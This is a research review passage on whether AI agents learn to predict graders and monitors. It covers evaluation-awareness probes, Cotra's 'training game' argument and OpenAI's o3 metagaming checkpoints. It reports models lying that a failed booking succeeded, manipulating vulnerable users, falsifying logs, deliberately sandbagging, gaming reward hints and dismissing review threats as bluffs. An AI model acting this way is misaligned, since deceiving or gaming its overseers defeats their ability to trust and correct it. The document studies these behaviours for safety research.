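Here *A* is the action the policy picks, *r* is the immediate reward, *S′* is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and estimates if this calculation gives the same answers with either model. A planner that needs only those policies and estimates plans equally well with the simpler model.

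For the agent that chooses between two reports, a model with just the four approval probabilities is value equivalent to a complete simulation of each reviewer's mind, as long as nothing else about the reviewers affects what happens later. Similarly, a model that omits a monitor is value equivalent to one that includes it, as long as the monitor's log never affects a reward or a later state that matters.

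Leaving things out of a model can even improve performance. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict every change in the environment as accurately as possible. They used three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was especially large when capacity was limited. As in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, limited capacity is a reason to leave out an overseer who makes no difference to the task.

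A language model will still hold general information about monitors, even if no later task rewards having it. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that classical ways of learning a model of an environment ignore how the model will be used, and so may capture irrelevant parts of the environment. Pretraining is similar in this respect.

An agent can also leave less out of its model as it becomes more general. Grimm and colleagues prove that each added policy or estimate can rule out more models if it isn't just a combination of the others. With enough of both, only a perfect model of the environment remains. This fits with the world-model theorems, in which an agent must handle a very wide range of goals. But thousands of programming tasks may not add any need to model a monitor if the monitor's behaviour never matters for any of them.

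### Why broad training might make the gain general

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that training a capable model on many tasks with human feedback would lead it to predict its raters. The essay follows an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research.

Cotra argues that a model with one narrow task can memorise what works, but Alex has to write software, play games, answer questions and give business advice. That is too much to memorise, so training favours general principles, including some intuitive psychology. Alex also gets many clues about the raters, who score its work, talk to it and ask it to help build models like itself. The raters make systematic mistakes, so in some episodes the answer that scores highest is one they would reject if they knew more. In these episodes, a model that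 predicts the raters can score higher than a straightforwardly honest one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game" and compares Alex to a college student who knows how a professor's political biases affect the marking of essays.

On this argument, honesty can at best earn as much reward as dishonesty, and only if no training episode offers a reward for dishonesty that Alex could recognise. More thoughtful raters wouldn't remove the incentive, because Alex would then gain by predicting them. Cotra assumes, as simplifications rather than forecasts, that the company is racing to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures.

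*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) starts from more ordinary benefits. A model follows requests better if it has information about what people usually want from such a system, and it chooses between plans better if it can judge its own abilities. The same information would let it find flaws in the feedback and exploit them only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Supervisors who penalise the exploits they catch may then be selecting for subtler ones. Ngo and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "pre-formal" conjecture and think it is worth doing before the risks become severe.

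Carlsmith argues that scheming could serve many different goals, so a model with any of them might have a reason to predict its graders. This explains why a model that already understands its training would use that understanding, but not how the model would acquire it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later tested parts of this reasoning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users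 while behaving properly with the rest.

This resembles the example of strict and lenient reviewers because the raters differ, the model has clues about which kind it faces, and the highest-scoring answer depends on the kind. The experiment confirms that mistaken feedback can reward harmful answers and that training can teach a model to identify the raters who give such feedback. However, the researchers designed the setting so that identifying these raters would raise the model's score, and the model may have learned only a rule that links signs of dependence to encouragement.

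In another of their settings, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. Because none of the users could see the failure, the model could gain from lying without distinguishing one user from another, and a fixed habit of hiding errors would have been enough.

Cotra's central step is that many separate gains of this kind will produce one general skill of predicting raters, rather than a large collection of habits. This is harder to test. Højmark and colleagues expect something similar, reasoning that tracking the grader's preferences scores well across many environments. They found that one OpenAI model's tendency to side with its grader rose over a reinforcement learning run, which supports Cotra's step but doesn't show that it holds for training in general.

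### Copying the judge or reporting the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which predicting an overseer competes directly with honesty. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People train one part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can give it feedback only on cases they understand.

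The reporter could learn either of two ways to answer. A "direct translator" converts the system's own information into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

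If the people who label the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it reproduces those mistakes. If they make none, the two reporters get identical scores in training, so the score alone can't determine which one training will produce.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems using causal influence diagrams. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every possible shift in its environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every agent that is robustly capable under the training reward will give the evaluator's best guess instead of its own.

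Suppose an agent is rewarded for agreeing with a reviewer who labels code files as correct or faulty. She always misses a certain timing bug, which is the only fault in 5% of the files. An agent that recognises every bug and answers honestly agrees with her on 95% of files, while one that copies her judgement agrees on all of them, so only the second earns the maximum reward.

The result is weaker if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another may then produce one that copies the evaluator, but it may also produce an honest one.

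The theorem about learnable mistakes comes close to showing that an agent must model its grader, since an agent can't copy someone's judgement in every situation without information that predicts it. But the theorem applies only to agents that perform perfectly. A very good agent could answer honestly and lose reward on 5% of files. The theorem also concerns agents that answer questions for an evaluator whose judgement sets the reward, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that doesn't affect the reward.

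### Honest work, habits and hidden monitors

One reason to doubt that training will favour prediction is that honest work may be simpler. Christiano and colleagues considered this possibility for the reporter. A direct translator only has to specify how each human concept corresponds to something in the system's own model, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour honesty. But the system's model could be so large and strange that translating it is more complex than simulating a person, whose reasoning doesn't grow as the system's model does.

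Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising. The system has already worked out what happened to the diamond, and a direct translator can reuse that work, whereas a human simulator must reason through the video as a person would. This advantage could disappear if the training questions require only easy human reasoning. The researchers left open whether a carefully chosen set of questions could reliably make the direct translator faster. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show how a penalty could fail, without showing that it usually would.

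Suppose that, instead of choosing between the two reports, the agent could write a clearer one that both kinds of reviewer approve 85% of the time. Perfect prediction of the reviewer would then raise the chance of approval by only 5 percentage points, and predictions less than 87.5% accurate would not raise it at all. The agent would gain more from extra effort on the report than from extra effort on predicting the reviewer. This is true only because both kinds of reviewer reward better work.

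Cotra discusses the hope that training naturally prefers honest strategies, and replies that relying on this would be risky when dishonesty predictably gets more reward. That reply is strong when raters make mistakes that a model can exploit. Cotra still thinks playing the training game is more likely when honesty gets just as much reward, but doesn't defend that claim in the essay.

An agent may also rely on habits instead of a model of its overseers. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that people trained to grab a ball by judging what they saw on camera. It learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. The robot exploited the raters' viewpoint, but it could have learned to do so simply because that position earned approval. Ngo and colleagues also mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated,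 stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Such simple organisms can detect a test without any information about the researchers' aims.

A model can rely on habit when the same mistake keeps earning reward. Predicting what graders will reward becomes more useful when graders and tasks vary, as they do in the broad training that Cotra describes. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a single model could do both, following rules of thumb to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reasoning explicitly about graders on agent tasks that resemble its training.

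None of this gives an agent a reason to predict a monitor that doesn't affect its reward. Cotra's arguments and those of Ngo and colleagues concern the people who supply the feedback. Skill at predicting those people might carry over to a monitor, but training would not have rewarded the agent for learning about the monitor itself. If developers lower the score of every attempt that sets off an alarm, the monitor does affect the reward, and an agent can gain by predicting what will set it off.

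## How much do models know about oversight before agent training, and does it grow with capability?

An agent starts out knowing something about oversight even if training never rewards it for learning about a silent monitor, because its base model has already processed a great deal of text about tests, audits and AI laboratories. If the base model can tell tests from ordinary use before it has done any work as an agent, then that knowledge didn't come from becoming skilled at long tasks. The knowledge might still grow as models become more capable, which would look like evidence that capable agents need it.

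Most of the research is about whether models can detect when they are being tested, with much less on whether they can predict what a particular reviewer will want.

### What a base model already contains

Heidari and colleagues applied their probe to six open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. They checked whether it could separate real chatbot conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick one ordinary prompt and one test prompt at random, then, leaving ties aside,

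AUROC = probability that the ordinary prompt gets the higher probe score.

A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and one that separates the prompts perfectly scores 1. The researchers built a probe for each of the layers a language model uses to process text. In all six models, the best layer's probe scored above 0.7, meaning it put more than seven in ten pairs in the right order. Random directions didn't separate the prompts this way.

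One model family, Olmo 3, also has public checkpoints from several stages of training. Pretraining had already produced the distinction in the base models. It became clearer after supervised finetuning and then changed little. Finetuning also changed the probe direction. The directions from the later checkpoints were almost identical to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction), but the base model's direction had a similarity to them of only 0.72 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.83 in the larger one.

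*Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that models learn to make this distinction from papers, articles and code that describe how developers build and test them. That is plausible, but a probe can't show which texts they learned it from.

### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Test questions tend to look different from ordinary requests. A benchmark question often has four lettered options and no typos, while a real user might write "hey can u fix this". A probe that separates the two may be detecting the layout.

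Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real users' opening messages, then had another model rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. It labelled none of the opening lines from a conversational benchmark as tests, even though they were. Making users' messages more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

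Devbunova then trained a second probe on examples in which layout no longer predicted the correct label. This probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test items. That suggests the model represents something beyond layout. But the second probe may rely on other shortcuts, because the rewritten messages all came from a single model with its own habits of phrasing, and the conversational test items all came from one dataset.

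Heidari and colleagues partly avoided the problem, because the paired prompts they used to build their probe match in style. But they tested the probe on honesty questions and real chats, which also differ in topic, style and length. Those differences could still account for some of its AUROC.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models directly whether conversations were tests. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, which vary layout and purpose separately, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done fairly well fell to about 0.5. When the researchers reworded a different set of prompts, one model's own answers became much less accurate, but a probe still separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The information was still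 present inside the model, although the probe could have been recognising subject matter, which rewording doesn't change.

Layout is evidence of a test, since few customers write their requests as four-option questions. A model that responds to layout therefore has information that predicts when somebody is grading it. But that information wouldn't help it at the payment company, where the reviewer and the monitor both see ordinary work in an ordinary format.

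### Models rarely write about it

Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness of testing in what the models wrote. They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). In every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The Olmo checkpoints show how the remainder changed during training:

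| Stage of training | Olmo 3 7B: answers scoring above 0 | Olmo 3 32B: answers scoring above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised finetuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

On individual prompts, the probe's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models a random direction did better than the probe. This is partly to be expected, because so few answers mentioned a test and all the prompts came from the same benchmark. The probe's direction can still affect what a model writes. When the researchers steered four of the models towards its test side, the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the three that gave clear results.

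Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found a similar pattern on 444 prompts that mostly asked for something harmful. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher after supervised finetuning. A simple explanation is that the model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which wrote some of the answers in the finetuning data. Bharadwaj and Kirk checked DeepSeek-R1's answers to 6,735 safety prompts and found that 21% raised the possibility of a test.

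The next stage trained Olmo on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test, and the rate at which Olmo mentioned one fell sharply. (Heidari and colleagues saw no such fall in the 32B model, perhaps because they used different prompts.) Reinforcement learning then raised the rate again.

So a model can learn to write about tests by imitation, without any task that rewards it. However, Olmo copied the habit from DeepSeek-R1, which may have acquired it through its own reinforcement learning on tasks. A change in what models write is also hard to interpret. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that models mentioned ways to exploit a task's scoring more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models reasoned about them more or just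 wrote down more of that reasoning.

### Predicting what people believe

Being able to spot a test is not enough to predict a reviewer. Suppose the payment agent moves a settings file while the reviewer is on holiday. She will look for it in the old place, and the agent can predict this only if it can distinguish what she believes from what is true. Psychologists test this ability, part of what they call theory of mind, with false-belief tasks. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone moves the book to a basket. The story ends "John looks for the book in the", and the correct next word is "box".

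Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such passages to 41 open-weight models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places. In 14 of the models, the answer reliably depended on whether John had seen the move. The best models chose correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with about 82.7% for people. One of those models was the base version of Olmo 2 13B, so a model can acquire much of this ability from text alone, without being trained as an agent or even as a chatbot.

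Models need a lot of text to develop this ability, though. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked it through pretraining. Pythia models, which had processed roughly a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models, performed at chance at every size. The smallest Olmo 2 model gained little from the extra text. Only the 7B and 13B versions improved, and only late in pretraining.

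Even then the ability was fragile. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, these two models beat chance on false beliefs only when the last sentence said that John "thinks" the book is somewhere, and did worse than chance when it said that he "looks for" the book. Finetuning and preference training improved the 13B model most on the harder "looks for" version. The word "thinks" also made models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character who had watched the move. When Rivière and colleagues asked about the character who had moved the object, the 13B model's answer changed depending on what the other character knew.

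Earlier tests had similar results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, and that GPT-3.5 failed when researchers made small changes to a story. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When researchers changed the bag to a transparent one, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 could still answer that she believed the label. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now years old, and the open-weight models in the newer studies are small by current standards, so these failures are a poor guide to what the best agents of late 2026 can do. The base-model results do show that models have some ability to predict people's beliefs before they get any practice at working with people.

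### Does detection grow with capability?

OpenAI has written that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, citing two early benchmarks. The first, the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024), covers seven kinds of knowledge a model might have about itself and its circumstances. One part asks whether a short piece of text comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) then built a larger benchmark for this question alone, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, compared with about 0.92 overall for people.

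Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that evaluation awareness grows with model size, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They ran probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. They measured how far the AUROC of each model's best layer was from 0.5, and reported that this distance follows a power law, so each doubling in model size multiplies it by the same factor. Such a law can't continue for long, because the distance can't exceed 0.5.

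The evidence also has problems within the range that Chaudhary and colleagues tested. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual results and possible training on benchmark questions, and their appendix shows that these models didn't follow the trend. Gemma-3-27B, which they kept, was an outlier too. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score at their best layer.

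*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* used the same prompts but compared more sizes within each family. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. With 400 prompts, chance can move an AUROC by a few hundredths, which might explain some of the variation in Qwen but is unlikely to explain Gemma's decline. When asked directly, the smallest Gemma model classified 77% of the prompts correctly and the largest about 51%, barely better than chance.

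Nayan and colleagues found that AUROC rose slowly with size across their 37 models, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting models reason before answering did not reliably raise it.

The best evidence for models closer to the frontier comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to come from a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

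Li and colleagues also found a serious flaw in how researchers had been making such comparisons. A transcript of real use contains replies from whichever model the user was talking to, and those replies affect the verdict. When six models judged one another's transcripts, all six rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Ideally it would explain none, and this effect could change which model ranked highest.

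Their correction works as follows:

1. Group the real-use transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them, and by whether they show chat or agent work.
2. Within each group, express every score as a distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations.
3. Convert these distances to the scale of scores that the judging model gives its own family's transcripts.
4. Combine the two versions: final score = 0.9 × original + 0.1 × adjusted.

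The adjusted version gets little weight because some groups are too small for their averages to be reliable. In a check on six models, the correction brought results closer to those from transcripts by models in the judge's own family. But the range of 0.76 to 0.89 comes from uncorrected scores, so small differences between those models mean little. The results are also not comparable with the 0.83 from 2025, since the transcripts differ. Because models are asked outright about testing, the benchmark measures what they can recognise when prompted, which may be far more than they would consider during a task.

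Models' knowledge of their own circumstances doesn't grow evenly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how well small and frontier models predicted their own behaviour on tests such as those for sycophancy and discrimination. The frontier models' reports about themselves were not significantly more accurate, and their predictions fitted smaller models about as well as the frontier models themselves. They had improved only at predicting how AI assistants behave in general. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 18 models and likewise found that some kinds of self-awareness don't rise in step with the overall score. These findings fit Carlsmith's distinction between general and self-locating information, since capable models may have a great deal of general information without a matching gain in the self-locating kind.

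### Suspicion among robot controllers

If capable agents tended to think about tests whenever they worked, this might show up in long tasks. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one task, the model had to put anything that needed to be kept cold in a fridge meant for reagents, and one of the items was a *Salmonella* culture. In some versions, the model gave a single answer about what to do. In the closed-loop versions, it controlled a robot step by step, seeing the result of each command before choosing the next. Models in early trials often suspected a test when they met the hazard straight away, so Alt put one or two routine jobs before it.

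Models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of the single-turn hazardous episodes with visible reasoning and 6% of the closed-loop ones. The lower closed-loop rate is surprising because those episodes gave models many more turns in which to voice suspicion, and half of them used a simulator whose camera images were not photorealistic. Absorbing, step-by-step work may make models less likely to consider whether they are being tested, or the routine jobs may have been more convincing when the model carried them out itself.

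Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2, which is among the strongest public models, showed none. That seems to count against suspicion growing with capability, but Alt warns against comparing the rates across models because complete reasoning was available only for the open-weight models. Alt had only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, which may leave things out, and the two GPT models rarely returned any reasoning.

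DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. The setting could partly explain this difference, since the model was also much safer in chat than in the simulator. In one episode it noted that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into acid. It had correctly detected the test but mispredicted what the evaluator wanted.

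### Why growth would not show that competence needs it

Even if every measure of detection rose smoothly with capability, that correlation alone wouldn't show that competence requires knowing about oversight. A larger model trained on more text will usually fix more bugs and answer more questions about Portuguese football, because size and text improve both, but fixing bugs doesn't require knowing about football. Information about oversight could increase for the same reason. An agent has more use for predicting a reviewer than for knowing football results, but the correlation can't show whether that use played any part.

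Release date also confounds the relationship between capability and knowledge of oversight. Newer models are generally more capable, and their training text can include more recent writing about AI testing, so a newer model may recognise a benchmark simply because more people have discussed it online.

Some of the apparent growth may also come from how it is measured. To score well when asked whether a conversation is a test, a model must understand the question and answer in the required form, and more capable models do both better. In the study of depth and scale, the smallest Llama 3.2 model had the highest probe score (0.873) of the 11 models, but it gave usable answers to only 60% of the direct questions, and about half of those were right. A larger model with the same information could score much higher just by answering properly.

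A more useful comparison would be between models with equal task skill but different amounts of information about oversight. Gemma 2 provides weak evidence that the two don't always increase together, since the largest of its three versions is the most capable and did worst at detection. But the probe may have missed information that the largest model has. Training the same model with and without text about AI testing would better show whether the correlation comes from what models have read or from what their tasks require.

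## Does training on capability tasks alone make models think more about graders?

Checkpoints from a single training run avoid the confounding in comparisons between different models. They have the same size and pretraining text, so a change between an early checkpoint and a late one most likely comes from the training in between.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya published a comparison of this kind on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, using the reinforcement learning run behind o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. As the run went on, the model became much more likely to reason about graders and monitors, even though it wasn't training on any alignment tasks (tasks about whether a model acts as its developers intend).

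### The o3 run

The checkpoints come from a stretch of RL aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested them on internal OpenAI datasets that measure skill at hard engineering tasks, and on tests from earlier work with Apollo Research that give a model an incentive to misbehave. In Log Falsification, for example, the model's instructions give it only one goal, which is to keep a treatment plant running. The readings then exceed a required limit, and the model must either log them honestly or falsify them. In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model fills in a private survey that will determine what powers it gets later. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.

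The researchers looked for two things in the chain of thought. The first was recognition that somebody is probably testing the model's alignment. The second was metagaming, which is broader because the model doesn't have to think it is in a test. An automated monitor flagged the chains of thought that contained metagaming.

Stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment set. It stayed at zero on the capability set, so the model hadn't just learned to say that every task was an alignment test. Metagaming rose on both sets. The rise on the capability set is more relevant here because engineering problems are closer to the work an agent would do in a job.

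However, when the model was asked afterwards which transcripts came from tests and which from real use, its answers did not improve significantly over this part of the run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model's propensity changed but not its capability. If so, RL mostly made the model bring up information it already had about testing. The model may also have learned to predict what graders reward, but the transcript exercise doesn't measure that.

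### Simpler explanations

In Log Falsification, the share of samples with metagaming climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, both per sample and per message. A model that writes longer chains of thought will mention more of everything, including graders, but that can't explain the rise there. The model may have been writing down more of what it had previously worked out silently.

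Another possibility is that the model became more sensitive to any mention of a test. Sandbagging QA, named after the practice of deliberately underperforming, tests this. The model finds out that it is in an evaluation and that its score will affect whether it gets deployed. In the default version, scoring above a threshold blocks deployment, while in the other version, scoring below it does. Evaluation awareness rose significantly over the run only in the default version, under many definitions of awareness.

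Both versions mention an evaluation and a threat to deployment, so those mentions alone can't explain the difference. The result fits the idea of value of information, because the model can just answer correctly if good scores lead to deployment, but if they prevent it, the best answer depends on what the evaluators want to see. In some transcripts, the model concluded that it was being tested on whether it was clever enough to fail on purpose, and it failed on purpose to "demonstrate cunning". A more mundane explanation is that the model speculates more because a test that penalises good answers is strange.

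Some of the metagaming was hard to spot because the model used unusual words for its overseers. It rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in the run, but later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring it. To find such words, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for ones that were far more common in the chains of thought than in ordinary web text, then read many transcripts by hand. The model also used "Redwood", apparently from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything related to AI safety or testing. A search for obvious words such as "grader" would have missed some of this reasoning, and probably more of it late in the run.

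The model also searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there. But it didn't become generally worse behaved. In the survey test, the rate of misbehaviour started high, fluctuated, and ended close to where it began. The researchers also found no sign of the villainous persona that some models adopt after training on bad behaviour.

It is less clear why metagaming increased. Cotra argues that training rewards a model for predicting its graders when they make mistakes it can exploit. But in this part of the o3 run, the rate of successful reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) remained very low across all the training environments. Metagaming may instead have helped the model work out what a correct solution required, for instance by guessing what hidden tests would check. Or it may not have helped at all, since RL reinforces whatever accompanies a successful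 attempt, including reasoning that contributed nothing. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the model with a version trained on the same tasks without metagaming.

### Tasks that drew almost none

Even at the end of the run, the model didn't think about graders on every task. In later discussion of the study, the researchers listed three settings where they saw almost no such reasoning:

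- very simple coding problems;
- single questions in a chat, such as a request to propose a new design for AI that combines vision, language and audio;
- a group of about 100 tasks involving actions that sound alarming but that the user has explicitly allowed, such as changing security permissions.

When asked to fix the bugs in a codebase, the model speculated a great deal about what hidden tests would check and how the grader worked.

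The one exception among the 100 permitted tasks asked for a convincing phishing email for a security training course, and the model reasoned at length about what the real test might be. Unlike the other tasks, this one required the model to produce something people could directly misuse, so the user's permission didn't settle whether the model should write it.

The researchers' informal rule for predicting when metagaming will appear is to imagine a model that has only ever done capability tasks and been rewarded for the outcome, and ask when it would find it useful to think about feedback. It would have little use for this on a simple coding problem, where there is little doubt about what counts as success, or when it has clear permission and so knows what to do. If this rule is right, metagaming depends on uncertainty about what the grader wants. But long-horizon tasks usually leave plenty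 of uncertainty about what counts as success, so an agent that does mostly long, difficult work might still metagame by default.

### What safety training changed

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last capability checkpoint they studied with the released model on three of the alignment tests:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming at release |
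|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the Impossible Coding Task, the model gets a software problem that it can't solve but may claim to have solved. Safety training barely reduced metagaming there. In Sandbagging QA, metagaming more than doubled and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples. The released model seems to have acted at least partly because of what its score would mean for its deployment or capabilities.

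In Log Falsification, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell too. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended, so that it no longer needed to think about who was checking, or it may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down. Both would produce the same figures, because the monitor can only read what the model writes. At the time of the study, the researchers were still working on a way to tell them apart.

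The second possibility is worth taking seriously because safety training also uses graders, so a model can pass it by predicting what they reward. If the model predicts wrongly, a small correction to its prediction may be easier to learn than the intended motives. Training directly against metagaming might not solve this, because the model could learn to hide it better.

The order of training doesn't seem to matter much either. OpenAI saw reasoning about the reward process increase when it gave more capability training to models that had already had safety training, though the researchers haven't studied this in depth.

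### A toy environment

The alignment tests are complicated, and the model's reasoning in them was often long and tangled. It seemed more concerned with what the grader would reward than with whether the scenario was real or a test of its alignment. The researchers at first thought it was trying to work out whether it was being tested, but it often correctly identified an alignment test, reasoned at length and then misbehaved anyway.

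*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler environment the researchers built to study this. The model receives an instruction about what number to output, along with a hint that an odd number would earn reward. Following the hint means ignoring the instruction. The researchers call the share of such cases in which the model outputs an odd number the "gaming rate". The prompt contains no story that the model might find suspicious, and the researchers can change one detail of it at a time.

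They compared an early checkpoint from the capability run, a late one and the released o3. The late checkpoint had the highest gaming rate however they worded the instructions, although the wording had a large effect on the rates themselves. Further variations tested possible explanations:

- **An obvious hint.** The model might use any hint that the prompt makes conspicuous. But it ignored the hint when the label was something like "cost" or "loss", and over the run it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade".
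- **Effort.** The experimenters encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously difficult to read. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.
- **Confusion.** The model might not have understood what its developers wanted. But the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to.
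- **Fear of being caught.** When the prompt said that auditors would check a certain percentage of responses, the model responded somewhat to the percentage. But it was still willing to follow the hint when an audit was almost certain.

In a final variation, the prompt stated that a human would review the model's reasoning whenever it violated the instructions. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, and often reasoned that the threat was a bluff. In one case it supposed that the dataset was too large for anyone to review. The model was thinking about its overseers but may have been predicting them badly, so a rise in metagaming isn't by itself evidence that a model predicts its overseers better.

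Safety training evidently reduced the gaming, since the released o3 did less of it than the late checkpoint. One of the researchers says that when o3 declines the hint, it discusses alignment tests explicitly and at length in its chain of thought. He suspects that this is often why it declines, but hadn't tested whether removing that reasoning would change the result. If he is right, safety training improved o3's behaviour in this environment without making it think less about being tested.

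Readers also disagreed about what goals could explain the gaming. One argued that the model's goal was simply reward in the present episode, since a model with longer-term plans would be foolish to reveal itself over something so trivial. The researcher replied that, before safety training, the model had faced little pressure to seem aligned, so it might not have seen any disadvantage in revealing itself. It also often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted the behaviour. He thinks nobody can tell yet which kind of goal this model had, but he doubts that it was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term aim, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

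### The dispute over "outside the scenario"

Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario". They borrow the word from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that their character doesn't have. A critic of the study objects that this boundary doesn't exist for a language model, which has only the text of the prompt, whereas players have read the rulebook and agree on what belongs to the game. The critic argues that any capable reader of a text will consider who wrote it and why.

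Suppose that Alice and Bob each send a model the same coding problem. Alice doesn't consider grading part of the task, while Bob expects the model to consider how he will assess its work as part of doing a good job. The same reasoning about graders is then metagaming for Alice's prompt but not for Bob's. To tell which prompt it has received, the model would have to think about the intentions of the prompt's author, who is also outside the scenario. It could avoid metagaming only by guessing correctly without thinking about the author.

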